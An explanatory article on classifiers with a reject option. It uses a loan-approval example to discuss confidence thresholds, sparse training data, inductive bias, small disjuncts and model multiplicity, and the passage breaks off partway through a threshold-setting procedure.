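# Reject options and manual fallback for classifiers where training data are sparse

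## Classifiers, confidence and the option not to answer

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort loan applications into "will repay" and "will default", or tissue samples into benign and malignant. It learns from training examples labelled with the correct class. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, however strange, but one with a reject option can also return no answer, and in many proposals a person then decides the case. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the research back to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970.

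Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its old loans, using each borrower's income and savings. In the bank's records, the two almost always rise together. Then a retired woman with a small pension and large savings applies. The records include many people with small incomes and many with large savings, but almost nobody with both. The classifier will still return a class for her, possibly with 95% confidence. If the answer is wrong, either she is refused a loan she would have repaid or the bank loses its money, and nothing in the score would have prompted anyone to check.

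Sparse training data and serious consequences tend to occur together. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, groups loan approval with medical diagnosis and prison sentencing as uses where a prediction can profoundly affect someone's life. A low-stakes use is a streaming service choosing a compression level every few seconds. Varshney adds that low-stakes uses tend to have enormous training sets and room to experiment, while in high-stakes uses it is often doubtful that the training examples represent the people the classifier will be used on.

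In *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, Van der Plas, Meert and Davis worked on classifiers that label sleep recordings by stage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives results for a model trained only on data from adults, which was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children. Adding a reject option based on how far a recording deviated from the training set removed the predictions for most of the children. This prevented errors, but two thirds of the model's answers on children were correct, so unless the rejector disproportionately removed wrong answers, it discarded about two right answers for every wrong one.

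### Input space and confidence

If a classifier uses two features, income and savings, its input space is a plane and each applicant is a point on it. With forty features the space has forty dimensions, but the geometry works the same way. Training divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes.

Confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the class it chose. A logistic model, one of the simplest classifiers, computes a score s, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probability is 0.5 on the boundary, where s = 0, and about 0.95 at s = 3. Confidence therefore grows with distance from the boundary, and the formula does not account for how many training examples lie near the input.

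That missing quantity is the input's data support, also known as the local training density. A sparse region is a part of the input space with few or no training examples. The retired applicant falls in one because two of her values, though common individually, almost never occur together. Her answer depends mostly on the learning method's built-in assumptions, known as its inductive bias.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

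A probability of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can do better than 50% at predicting the toss of a fair coin, even after watching another thousand tosses. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from real randomness or overlap between classes. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

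A single probability can't show whether an outcome is uncertain because it is random or because we know too little about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the average chance of heads is 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair.

The division between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the features used. Borrowers who repay and borrowers who default may overlap heavily on income alone, then separate cleanly once the bank adds savings as a second feature. In that case, the apparently irreducible noise was due to a missing feature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features increases epistemic uncertainty, because fitting a model in a higher-dimensional space takes more data. A bank that collects more facts about each applicant also creates new rare combinations. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in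 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the usual numerical split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features.

### Rejection, coverage and selective risk

Hendrickx and colleagues describe a model with a reject option as a pair. The predictor h maps an input x to a class. The rejector r maps it to a number, and a threshold τ turns that number into a decision:

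m(x) = h(x) if r(x) ≥ τ
m(x) = no answer if r(x) < τ

The rejector may work from the input itself, from the predictor's confidence, or from both.

Coverage is the share of inputs such a model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. The table below shows ten invented loans. The bank made all of them before it had a classifier, so it knows how each one ended. "Similar past loans" gives the data support for each loan.

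| Loan | Similar past loans | Classifier's answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | repay | 0.98 | repaid |
| 2 | 385 | repay | 0.96 | repaid |
| 3 | 0 | default | 0.95 | repaid |
| 4 | 290 | default | 0.93 | defaulted |
| 5 | 350 | repay | 0.90 | repaid |
| 6 | 220 | repay | 0.84 | repaid |
| 7 | 180 | default | 0.77 | defaulted |
| 8 | 240 | repay | 0.66 | defaulted |
| 9 | 310 | repay | 0.58 | repaid |
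| 10 | 270 | default | 0.53 | repaid |

With no rejector, coverage is 100% and the classifier gets loans 3, 8 and 10 wrong, an error rate of 30%. If r is the confidence and τ is 0.70, the classifier answers only the first seven of the ten loans, so coverage is 70%. One of those answers is wrong (loan 3), so selective risk is 1/7, about 14%. Of the three rejected loans, the classifier would have got two wrong (loans 8 and 10) and one right (loan 9).

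Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk further but reduces coverage, and researchers plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve. Raising it can also increase the risk. At τ = 0.94 the model answers only loans 1, 2 and 3, and selective risk rises to 33%, which is worse than having no rejector. The model is wrong about loan 3 but highly confident, so a confidence threshold rejects that loan only after rejecting nearly all the others.

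A designer can set the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls these the bounded-improvement model and the bounded-abstention model, respectively. A designer can also assign a penalty to each rejection and minimise the total loss.

Coverage and selective risk are defined over a whole population of inputs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the probability mass of the region where the classifier answers. A test set only gives an estimate of coverage, and ten loans would give a very poor one. Both numbers are also averages, so they can hide what happens to small groups. If one applicant in a thousand has the pension-and-savings combination and the classifier answers nearly everything, getting all of those applicants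 wrong would raise selective risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Loans 8 to 10 and loan 3 are troublesome for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues separate the reasons with a standard decomposition of the expected squared error at an input x:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the true labels among cases with identical features. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all the training sets that could have been drawn. Variance is how much the prediction for a given case would change from one such training set to another.

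Ambiguity rejection is for inputs where the classes overlap (high noise) or the model has the wrong shape (high bias), such as a straight boundary where the true one curves. Novelty rejection is for inputs where variance is high because no nearby training examples determine the answer. The survey lists several causes. The training sample may have missed a group, such as patients with a rare disease. One class may be so small that the learning method effectively ignores it. The data may also change after training, through drift or because someone is deliberately trying to mislead the model.

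Hendrickx and colleagues present the two scenarios as mutually exclusive, which looks too neat. An applicant can be unlike anyone in the records and also belong to a group whose repayment is inherently unpredictable, and their own discussion of combining rejectors allows for regions where both scenarios apply. The variance criterion can also misclassify cases. A rigid model, such as a straight line fitted to a great many records, can return the same wrong answer far from the data whichever training set it gets. The formula would treat this error as bias, and therefore as ambiguity, although the problem is that the data included nobody like the applicant.

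Other researchers separate ambiguity from novelty slightly differently. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, tie ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty only, and treat a badly chosen type of model as a reason to switch to a different one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count mislabelled training examples as a source of ambiguity. All three groups assign inputs with little or no training data around them to novelty rejection, which is the point that matters most for sparse regions.

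### Three architectures

A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor. It estimates how unusual each input is and passes on only the ordinary ones. The sleep-stage rejector was of this type and used the Local Outlier Factor, a score that compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. An engineer can add such a filter to any existing classifier without retraining it. However, the filter never uses the predictor's output, and Hendrickx and colleagues report that this often makes its rejections worse than they could be.

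It also explains why a separated rejector can usually detect only novelty. Loan 10 has 270 similar loans in the records, so a filter that measures how common an input is will accept it. But those similar borrowers split almost evenly between repaying and defaulting, and detecting that requires an estimate of how likely each class is given the input. The predictor normally supplies that estimate. A separated rejector could learn its own, but it would then be a second classifier. The survey therefore uses the word "typically" and cites one exception, a 2020 paper by Asif and Minhas.

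A dependent rejector works from the predictor's output, and it too can be added to an existing classifier. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) describes the common form for linear models, a threshold on distance from the boundary that the designer sets after training. The threshold catches loans 8 to 10 but misses loan 3. A dependent rejector can also handle novelty if its confidence function measures resemblance to the training data. Its performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of that function, whose quality is usually hard to evaluate.

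In an integrated rejector, a single model learns to predict and to reject at the same time, with "no answer" as one more possible output. For example, *SelectiveNet* (2019) is a neural network with an additional output for rejection. Joint training lets prediction and rejection adapt to each other, but any change to the rejection rule requires retraining the whole model.

Designers can also combine rejectors. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) specifies a system that accepts the classifier's answer only if it passes two tests, one of them based on distance. The distance test rejects an input if its mean distance to the k nearest training examples of the predicted class exceeds the 95th percentile of the same measure for held-out examples. It will therefore also reject about one ordinary case in twenty. Applied to the ten loans, a rule that rejects any case with confidence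 below 0.70 or fewer than five similar past loans leaves six answers, all correct, at 60% coverage.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues get both ambiguity and novelty rejection from one method, conformal prediction. It tries each possible label on the new input, measures how strange the pair looks compared with earlier examples, and keeps the label if more than a chosen share of those examples look at least as strange. With two classes, the method gives an answer if one label remains, rejects the input as ambiguous if both remain, and rejects it as novel if neither does. Novelty rejection depends on how strangeness is measured. If the measure comes from the classifier's own output, a confident answer in a region with no training examples will look normal and be accepted.

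### Where the views divide

The main disagreement is over what should trigger a rejection. One view is that a case should be rejected when the classifier's confidence is low. A second is that a lack of nearby data is sufficient reason, whatever the confidence. A third is that a case should be rejected when models that fit the training data about equally well disagree on it. Varshney firmly opposes the first view where data are sparse, calling distance from the decision boundary "fairly meaningless" there, and recommends always sending rare combinations of features to manual examination.

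That recommendation leaves open what should happen next. Ruggieri and Pugnana suggest that the system can abstain, pass the case to another model or a human expert, or give the user an estimate of the uncertainty. Selective risk can't be used to choose between these options because it excludes rejected cases. If the bank's classifier returns no answer for the retired applicant, its record improves or stays free of errors, but a loan officer with equally little experience of people like her may still get the decision wrong.

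## Why answers in sparse regions come from assumptions

Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimisation. The training program searches a family of functions for the one with the smallest average loss on the training examples:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, m

Here m is the number of examples, xᵢ holds the features of example i, yᵢ is its correct class, and the loss L grows as the answer gets worse. For a logistic classifier, L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. A probability of 95% gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0.

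The bank cares about the true risk, the average loss over everyone who might apply. With enough examples and a family of functions that isn't too complex, the empirical risk comes close to the true risk. But both are averages. If a region A of the input space holds m_A of the m examples, it contributes the average loss in A multiplied by m_A/m to the empirical risk. When m_A is zero, the contribution is zero, whatever the function does there. Two functions that give opposite answers throughout A but agree everywhere else then have the same empirical risk.

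Empty regions are normal. Forty yes/no features have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, so even ten million records fill only about one in 100,000 of them. Varshney notes that in empty regions, only the inductive bias shapes the function. That bias includes the family of functions, any penalty the designer adds to the loss (regularisation), and the procedure that searches for the minimum loss.

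### The two-feature example

Let x1 be a borrower's savings and x2 the borrower's income, each measured in standard deviations from the bank's average. The two are almost always equal in the bank's records. The bank fits a logistic classifier with the score s = w1·x1 + w2·x2, where a positive score predicts repayment. A borrower with x1 = x2 = x has the score (w1 + w2)·x, so these records determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose the best-fitting sum is 6.

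The retired applicant has savings two standard deviations above average and an income one below, which puts her at (2, −1).

| Weights (w1, w2) | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (2, −1) | Probability that she repays | w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 0.95 | 18 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 12 | 1.00 | 36 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | −6 | 0.002 | 36 |

With the first pair of weights, savings and income are interchangeable. With the second, only savings count, and with the third, only income counts. These are very different rules for lending, but all three fit the ordinary borrowers equally well.

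Substituting w2 = 6 − w1 gives s = 6·x2 + w1·(x1 − x2), so the effect of the unknown weight w1 on the score is proportional to the gap between the two features. As w1 increases from 0 to 6, the score of a borrower at (1, 0.9), whose gap is 0.1, rises only from 5.4 to 6.0. The retired applicant's gap is 3, so her score rises from −6 to 12.

Designers commonly add a small multiple of w1² + w2² to the loss to discourage large weights. Among all pairs that sum to 6, (3, 3) has the smallest sum of squares, so a light penalty leads to those weights, and the resulting 95% confidence that she will repay comes from the penalty.

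The prediction also depends on the units. Suppose the bank had recorded savings in units twice as large, halving every value. The same penalty would favour weights equivalent to (1.2, 4.8) in the original units. Her score would be −2.4, and the classifier would predict default with 92% confidence, although nothing about her or any past borrower had changed. Engineers usually put all features on a common scale before training, which stops the recording units from affecting the prediction, but the choice of scale is itself an assumption about how the features compare.

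The problem remains without the penalty. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts from some initial weights and improves them in small steps. On records where x1 = x2, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (3, 3). Starting from (1, −1), it ends at (4, 2) and gives her a 99.8% chance of repaying, and from (−1, 1) it ends at (2, 4) and gives her 50%. A different family of functions would have a similar problem. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and savings and income separate these records equally well. She gets the loan if the tree splits on savings but not if it splits on income, and the order of the columns in the bank's spreadsheet may determine which it uses.

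The two features are almost always equal, but the records contain a few exceptions. If three past borrowers had large savings and small incomes, a linear model would use only their records to divide the sum between the two weights. Her answer would then depend on how those three loans turned out and on whether the true relationship is linear.

### The need for bias

Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that no learning method can avoid this. He defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the training examples. Suppose the bank records only whether savings and income are high or low, which gives four types of applicant. The records cover two types: those with both high, who repaid, and those with both low, who defaulted. There are 16 ways to assign "repay" or "default" to the four types, and four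 of them fit the records. Those four split evenly on each unseen type. For example, two approve people with high savings and a low income, and two refuse them. A learner without bias therefore has no basis for a prediction on any type it hasn't seen, and can only repeat its records.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a much more general result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, about off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs that don't appear in the training set. If the loss counts mistakes, then for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many possible target functions on which the first does better as on which the second does. Cross-validation, the standard practice of holding out part of the data and choosing whichever algorithm does best on it, is no exception. Averaged over all targets, it does no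 better than choosing the algorithm that does worst on the held-out data. Wolpert concludes that a low training error, a simple family of functions and a large training set, even in combination, do not guarantee a high probability of low error off the training set.

It is easy to read too much into the theorem because it gives equal weight to every conceivable target, including ones that are implausible for lending, in which two applicants with almost identical finances have unrelated outcomes. An earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995), also reports that the symmetry fails for some other losses, such as squared error, and that cross-validation may have a better worst case than its opposite.

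*Generalization to Unseen Cases* (Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, 2006) gives a more direct reply, showing that the off-training-set error can differ from the ordinary error rate by at most the probability that a new input exactly repeats a training input. That probability is probably small if the training set itself contains few repeats. For a dataset of 4,177 abalone with no repeats, the two error rates differ by at most 3.8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 32,562 census records with 25 repeats, the limit was 9.6 points, and for 699 breast cancer cases with 236 repeats, the method gave no useful limit.

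So good performance usually carries over to unseen inputs on average. But "unseen" inputs include a borrower whose savings differ by one dollar from those of someone in the records, and such near-copies can make up most of the average. Roos and colleagues answer the claim that training data provide no information about unseen cases, but their result is an average, so it doesn't guarantee good performance on the retired applicant.

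### Rules that cover few examples

With decision trees and rule lists, researchers can count the training examples behind each answer and check how accuracy depends on that number. These classifiers consist of rules such as "if savings are high and the applicant owns a home, predict repayment". Researchers call each rule a disjunct and define its size as the number of training examples it classifies correctly.

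In *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (1995), Weiss credits Holte, Acker and Porter's *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (1989) with showing that the learner's bias can make small disjuncts error-prone. Many rule learners prefer the most general rule that fits the training data. With hundreds of borrowers nearby, counterexamples limit how far a rule can extend, but a rule based on three borrowers can extend over a wide area before it reaches a counterexample.

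Weiss looked for causes in the data, using artificial examples so that rarity could be controlled. Each example had five yes/no features, which makes 32 distinct cases. The two commonest cases occurred 16 times as often as each of the 16 rarest. In one version, the class depended on whether the number of "yes" values was odd or even. Weiss trained C4.5, a widely used program for building decision trees, and measured its error separately for common and rare cases:

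| Condition | Error on the commonest cases | Error on the rarest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of feature values corrupted | 15.5% | 36.0% |
| Only 125 training examples, no corruption | 0% | 26.3% |
| One feature hidden from the classifier | 0% | 85% |

When Weiss made all 32 cases equally common and corrupted 5% of the feature values, the error rate no longer varied in this way. The errors come from a case being rare relative to other cases. If one case is 100 times as common as another that differs from it in a single feature, corrupting 2% of that feature's values produces about two false copies of the rare case for every real one, and the tree learns the wrong class. The 85% error rate is worse than guessing for a similar reason. Hiding a feature makes each rare case look identical to another case of the opposite class, and the tree predicts the class of whichever is more common.

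Artificial data can't show how often this happens in practice. In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss examined classifiers trained on 30 real datasets. One dataset, Vote, records how 435 members of the US Congress voted, and the task is to predict each member's party. C4.5 had an error rate of 6.9% on this task. Rules of size 0 to 4 accounted for 5.1% of its correct answers and 73% of its errors, so they were wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing at random between two parties.

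Some rules had size 0 because C4.5 creates a branch for every possible value of the feature it splits on, even values that no training example at that point has. It labels each empty branch with the most common class at the split above, so a built-in convention supplies the answer where there are no data. Rules of size 0 and 1 together accounted for about 60% of all errors on Vote.

To compare datasets, Weiss defined a measure called error concentration. He sorted the rules from smallest to largest and added them one at a time, plotting the percentage of all errors covered so far against the percentage of all correct answers covered. Error concentration is the fraction of the area above the diagonal that lies under this curve. It is +1 if the smallest rules make all the errors before contributing any correct answer, 0 if rule size makes no difference and the curve follows the diagonal, and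 −1 if the largest rules make all the errors. The Vote dataset scored 0.848. The average over the 30 datasets was 0.471 for C4.5 and 0.445 for Ripper, a program that learns rule sets.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. Every classifier with an error rate below 12% had an error concentration above 0.5, but on one marketing dataset, where C4.5 was wrong 46% of the time, its error concentration was 0.040 and Ripper's was slightly negative. A classifier that has learned a task well tends to make its remaining mistakes in rules with little support, while one that has barely learned the task makes mistakes everywhere. In that case, the number of examples behind a rule is a poor guide to its accuracy.

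When Weiss increased the training data ninefold, C4.5's average error fell from 23.4% to 18.4%, but its errors became more concentrated in small rules, with error concentration rising from 0.347 to 0.471. The extra examples made the large rules very accurate and let the tree form new small rules for cases that had previously been too rare to detect. Class imbalance explains part of this concentration, since small rules more often predict the rarer class, which is harder to predict correctly. In a related set of 26 datasets, balancing the classes lowered error concentration from 0.496 to 0.396.

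Learning programs usually prune, which means that they delete rules with little support and let broader rules cover those cases. Pruning reduced C4.5's error concentration from 0.471 to 0.375 and Ripper's from 0.445 to 0.206, and it reduced the average error of both. That sounds like a cure, but Weiss also measured the error rate when C4.5 answered only with its largest rules, which is a simple reject option:

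| Share of training examples covered by the rules in use | Error without pruning | Error with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| 70% | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 18.4% | 17.5% |

Pruning helps only a classifier that has to answer nearly every case. It moves unusual cases into broad rules, where some get wrong answers that appear to be supported by hundreds of examples. If a designer plans to reject poorly supported cases, pruning first removes information about which cases those are.

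The size of a rule is only a rough measure of how much training data lies near it. Weiss found that mislabelled examples also produce small rules, which may lie in regions with plenty of data. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so these experiments covered rare inputs but few that were entirely unlike the training data.

### Models that tie on ordinary tests

Larger models have the same problem as the weights (3, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 6). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, calls a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers usually treat such models as equivalent, and the paper argues that this is a major reason models fail after deployment.

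In a standard epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infection lasts. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately. To use invented numbers, growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with ten-day infections and β = 0.7 with two-day infections equally well. If nobody intervenes, the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 51%.

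D'Amour and colleagues' genetic experiment closely resembles the two-feature example. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so within one population several variants can be nearly interchangeable as predictors of a trait. The researchers built 1,000 predictors that used different selections of such variants, then tested them on a population with different ancestry, where the variants occur together less reliably. The rank correlation between a predictor's performance in the original population and in the new one was 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Choosing the predictor that scored best in the original population was therefore little better than choosing one at random for the new population.

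They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracies varied much more on stress tests, which use images altered or chosen to probe a particular weakness. These experiments are six years old, and altered images aren't the same as rare feature combinations. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the network's age. When ordinary data fit several possible models about equally well, an arbitrary factor such as the seed determines which one training produces.

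Research since then has mostly used the term model multiplicity, and calls a set of models with about equally good accuracy a Rashomon set. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for sparse regions. On tabular data like the bank's, the predictions of equally plausible models varied more in the fifth of cases with the lowest data density than in the fifth with the highest. The variation also grew as the researchers gradually blended real records into random noise. This is a correlation, and all the models may still agree on some sparse inputs.

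*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) studied medical classifiers and found patients whose prediction depended on the random seed. Higher accuracy limited how often this could happen, because with two classes, two models that are each wrong on 1% of cases can disagree on at most 2% of them, but that 2% could include every member of a small group. The paper also found cases where the models all gave the same wrong answer because they shared a bias.

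In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) derived a relationship between class overlap and multiplicity, the disagreement between models. Among closely related datasets, those with more overlap had less multiplicity. A plausible reason is that overlapping classes fill the area around the boundary with examples, which limit where the boundary can go, while a wide empty gap between classes leaves room for many boundaries. If so, multiplicity is more closely related to a shortage of data than to ambiguity.

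*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents three methods that reduced disagreement between competing models while keeping accuracy competitive. The first corrects training labels that no good model can reproduce, the second uses validation data to repair models that are biased in the area around an input, and the third reconciles pairs of models that disagree there. But the second method needs labelled cases near the input, and an empty region has none. Correcting odd labels is also risky where data are sparse. A single record of a borrower who defaulted despite large savings may be a clerical error or the only example of a real pattern, and Weiss attributes much of the difficulty of learning from noisy data to confusing the two.

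### When a good assumption is enough

Inductive biases often work, but an answer that comes from an assumption is only as good as the assumption. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, applies the same filters at every position in a picture, so it can recognise a cat in a corner where no training image had one. Similarly, if savings and income really are interchangeable as sources of repayment, the weights (3, 3) are correct and the retired applicant's 95% is an accurate probability.

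A weak assumption is sometimes enough to settle the answer where data are sparse. Suppose the bank assumes only that the score is linear and that neither more savings nor more income makes a borrower less likely to repay, so neither weight is negative. An applicant at (3, 0.5) is also far from the usual pattern, but the score is 3 + 2.5·w1, which lies between 3 and 18 for every allowed value of w1, so the probability of repayment is at least 95%. At (2, −1), the same assumption still permits any score from −6 to 12. Where nearby data are scarce, the remaining uncertainty therefore depends on what the bank can justifiably assume.

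The justification has to come from outside the records. Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that reasoning alone can't establish a link between fitting a training set and being accurate outside it, so relying on such a link means making an assumption about the physical world. Held-out data can support that assumption where there are held-out cases. But the bank's held-out loans come from the same records and have the same gaps, and the three pairs of weights get identical scores on borrowers whose savings and income match. A lending expert who knows how pensioners repay could choose among the pairs, as could a bank with records from a retirement town.

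Testing on a few held-out exceptions doesn't help much. If one applicant in a thousand has large savings and a small income, a test set of 2,000 loans will contain about two. Even if the classifier gets both right, a classifier that is right about such applicants only 22% of the time would still get both right about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the error rate in this group is below 5%, the bank would need 59 such cases without a mistake, which means a test set of about 59,000 loans. It could collect these cases sooner by seeking out such applicants and lending to them regardless of the classifier's prediction, if it is willing to bear the defaults.

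## The view that the classifier's own confidence is enough

The theory behind this view began with machines for reading business documents. C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on recognising numerals printed in magnetic ink, which a reading head turns into electrical signals. Worn printing and electrical noise can make two numerals hard to tell apart. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) proposes that the machine should either name a character or reject the signal, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The paper allows a different loss for each mistake, because misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a 9.

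### Chow's rule

In the simplest version, a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely class at input x. Naming that class has an expected cost of 1 − p(x), so rejecting is cheaper when

1 − p(x) > d, or equivalently p(x) < 1 − d.

No rule has a lower expected loss than Chow's rule. A rule's overall expected loss is the average, over all inputs, of its expected loss at each input. What the rule does at one input does not affect the loss at any other, so minimizing the expected loss at every input minimizes the overall loss. At x, the best answer has an expected loss of 1 − p(x) and a rejection has a loss of d. Chow's rule always chooses the option with the smaller loss.

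The rule also makes the fewest errors for its rejection rate. Any other rule with the same rejection rate accepts some cases with p(x) below 1 − d in place of cases above it, and each swap adds expected errors.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) added a general relation between errors and rejections that lets us calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose the bank lowers the rejection threshold d from 0.11 to 0.10, and the rule then rejects another 2% of applicants. Each of them had an error probability of between 10% and 11%, so the share of all applicants who get a wrong answer falls by about 0.2 percentage points. The bank can calculate the error rate by adding up such steps, without knowing any loan outcomes, provided the probabilities are right.

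If d = 0.1, a manual review costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision. With the weights (3, 3), the retired applicant at (2, −1) has a 95% chance of repaying. The expected cost of answering is 0.05, half the cost of a review, so the rule accepts the classifier's answer. If the 95% is correct, this is the right decision, even though the bank has never seen anyone like her. Reviewing 100 such applicants would cost as much as 10 wrong decisions and could prevent about 5. The best argument for the view is that once the probability is right, the number of similar past loans does not affect whether the classifier should answer.

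But the proof assumes that the bank knows the true class probabilities, and the bank has only estimates. Chow's 1957 paper took the statistics of the noise as given. In practice, designers put estimates into the same formula, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) describes. For the retired applicant, the weights (6, 0) and (0, 6) give opposite answers, each with confidence above 99%. Chow's rule with d = 0.1 accepts both, though at least one must be badly overconfident.

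### When the probabilities are estimates

Hendrickx and colleagues call Chow's rule inappropriate when the probabilities are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows why with a simple example in which two classes overlap. In the overlap, the classifier overestimates the probability of the first class and underestimates that of the second. No single threshold works for both classes, because one high enough to reject the doubtful cases of the first also rejects cases of the second that the classifier should accept.

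Their remedy is a separate threshold for each predicted class. They tested it on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, which two classifiers sorted into five types of ground cover. Separate thresholds gave better accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours a rule with five thresholds over a rule with one.

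Separate thresholds for each class wouldn't help with the retired applicant. An ordinary borrower at (0.5, 0.5) has the same score, 3, and the same predicted class, so any threshold on the score would treat the two alike. Fumera and colleagues also assume that the probability estimates are poor where the classes overlap and good where one class is far more likely, but in a sparse region a high estimated probability can have a large error.

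Defenders of confidence thresholds can reply that the probabilities needn't be accurate. The score only has to rank cases correctly, so that a threshold can separate the cases that deserve an answer from the others. The practical methods rely on this requirement, which is much weaker than Chow's. A score can still fail to meet it, as the borrower at (0.5, 0.5) shows, because it can't rank one person above another if it gives both the same value.

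### Margin bands and softmax thresholds

A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. For a linear boundary w·x + b = 0, the distance of an input from the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The designer chooses a distance τ, and the system gives no answer to inputs closer to the boundary than τ. The rejected inputs lie in a band between two parallel surfaces, one on each side of the boundary.

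On the bank's records, the boundary would be roughly the line x1 + x2 = 0. With the logistic weights (3, 3), confidence reaches 90% at a distance of 0.52 from that line. The retired applicant is at 0.71, just outside the rejection band, so she gets an answer. Hendrickx and colleagues also cite a design that rejects inputs unusually far from the boundary because they may be novel. That design wouldn't reject her either, because an ordinary borrower at (1, 1) is twice as far from the boundary as she is.

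Neural networks usually end in a softmax layer, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 94%, 5% and 2%. The system takes the highest probability as its confidence and rejects the input if that confidence is below the threshold. With two classes, softmax is the logistic formula again, so confidence can be very high for inputs far from any training data.

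*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* reports that, on two image datasets, a threshold on the highest softmax value did as well as a method based on repeated randomised runs of the network, and on a third it did better. The paper gives no rigorous explanation of why this value works as a confidence score. As evidence, it shows that for images classified as the digit 8, the active neurons in the second-to-last layer respond more strongly on average when the classification is right.

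A confidence threshold is practical because it needs no second model or measure of distance between applicants, and has only one number to tune. Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) chose this approach for Brazilian health data in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, partly to avoid the computation needed to run many models and the difficulty of assigning an explicit penalty to rejection.

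Supporters of this view first calibrate the probabilities, fitting a curve so that predictions of 95% come true about 95% of the time. But calibration only holds on average across everyone with a similar score. At the bank, almost all of these people are ordinary borrowers, so a well-calibrated 95% could still be wrong for the retired applicant.

Their method also removes training examples that are hard for several algorithms to classify. This tends to raise confidence on the easier cases, but Valeriano and colleagues warn that it can discard rare, informative examples. At the bank, those could be the few past borrowers with large savings and small incomes.

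Hendrickx and colleagues note that a single threshold is also easy to explain. However, using one means assuming that confidence is equally reliable across the whole input space. Designers can instead set different thresholds for different regions, but that takes more data, and a sparse region has too little for its own threshold.

### Thresholds that guarantee a selective risk

A designer who doesn't trust the probabilities can use held-out cases with known outcomes to set the threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* introduced a procedure for this in 2017. The user chooses a target risk and a small probability δ that the risk on accepted cases exceeds that target.

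1. Run the classifier on m held-out examples and sort them by confidence.
2. Try the confidence of the middle example as the threshold. Count the n examples the classifier would answer and the e errors among them.
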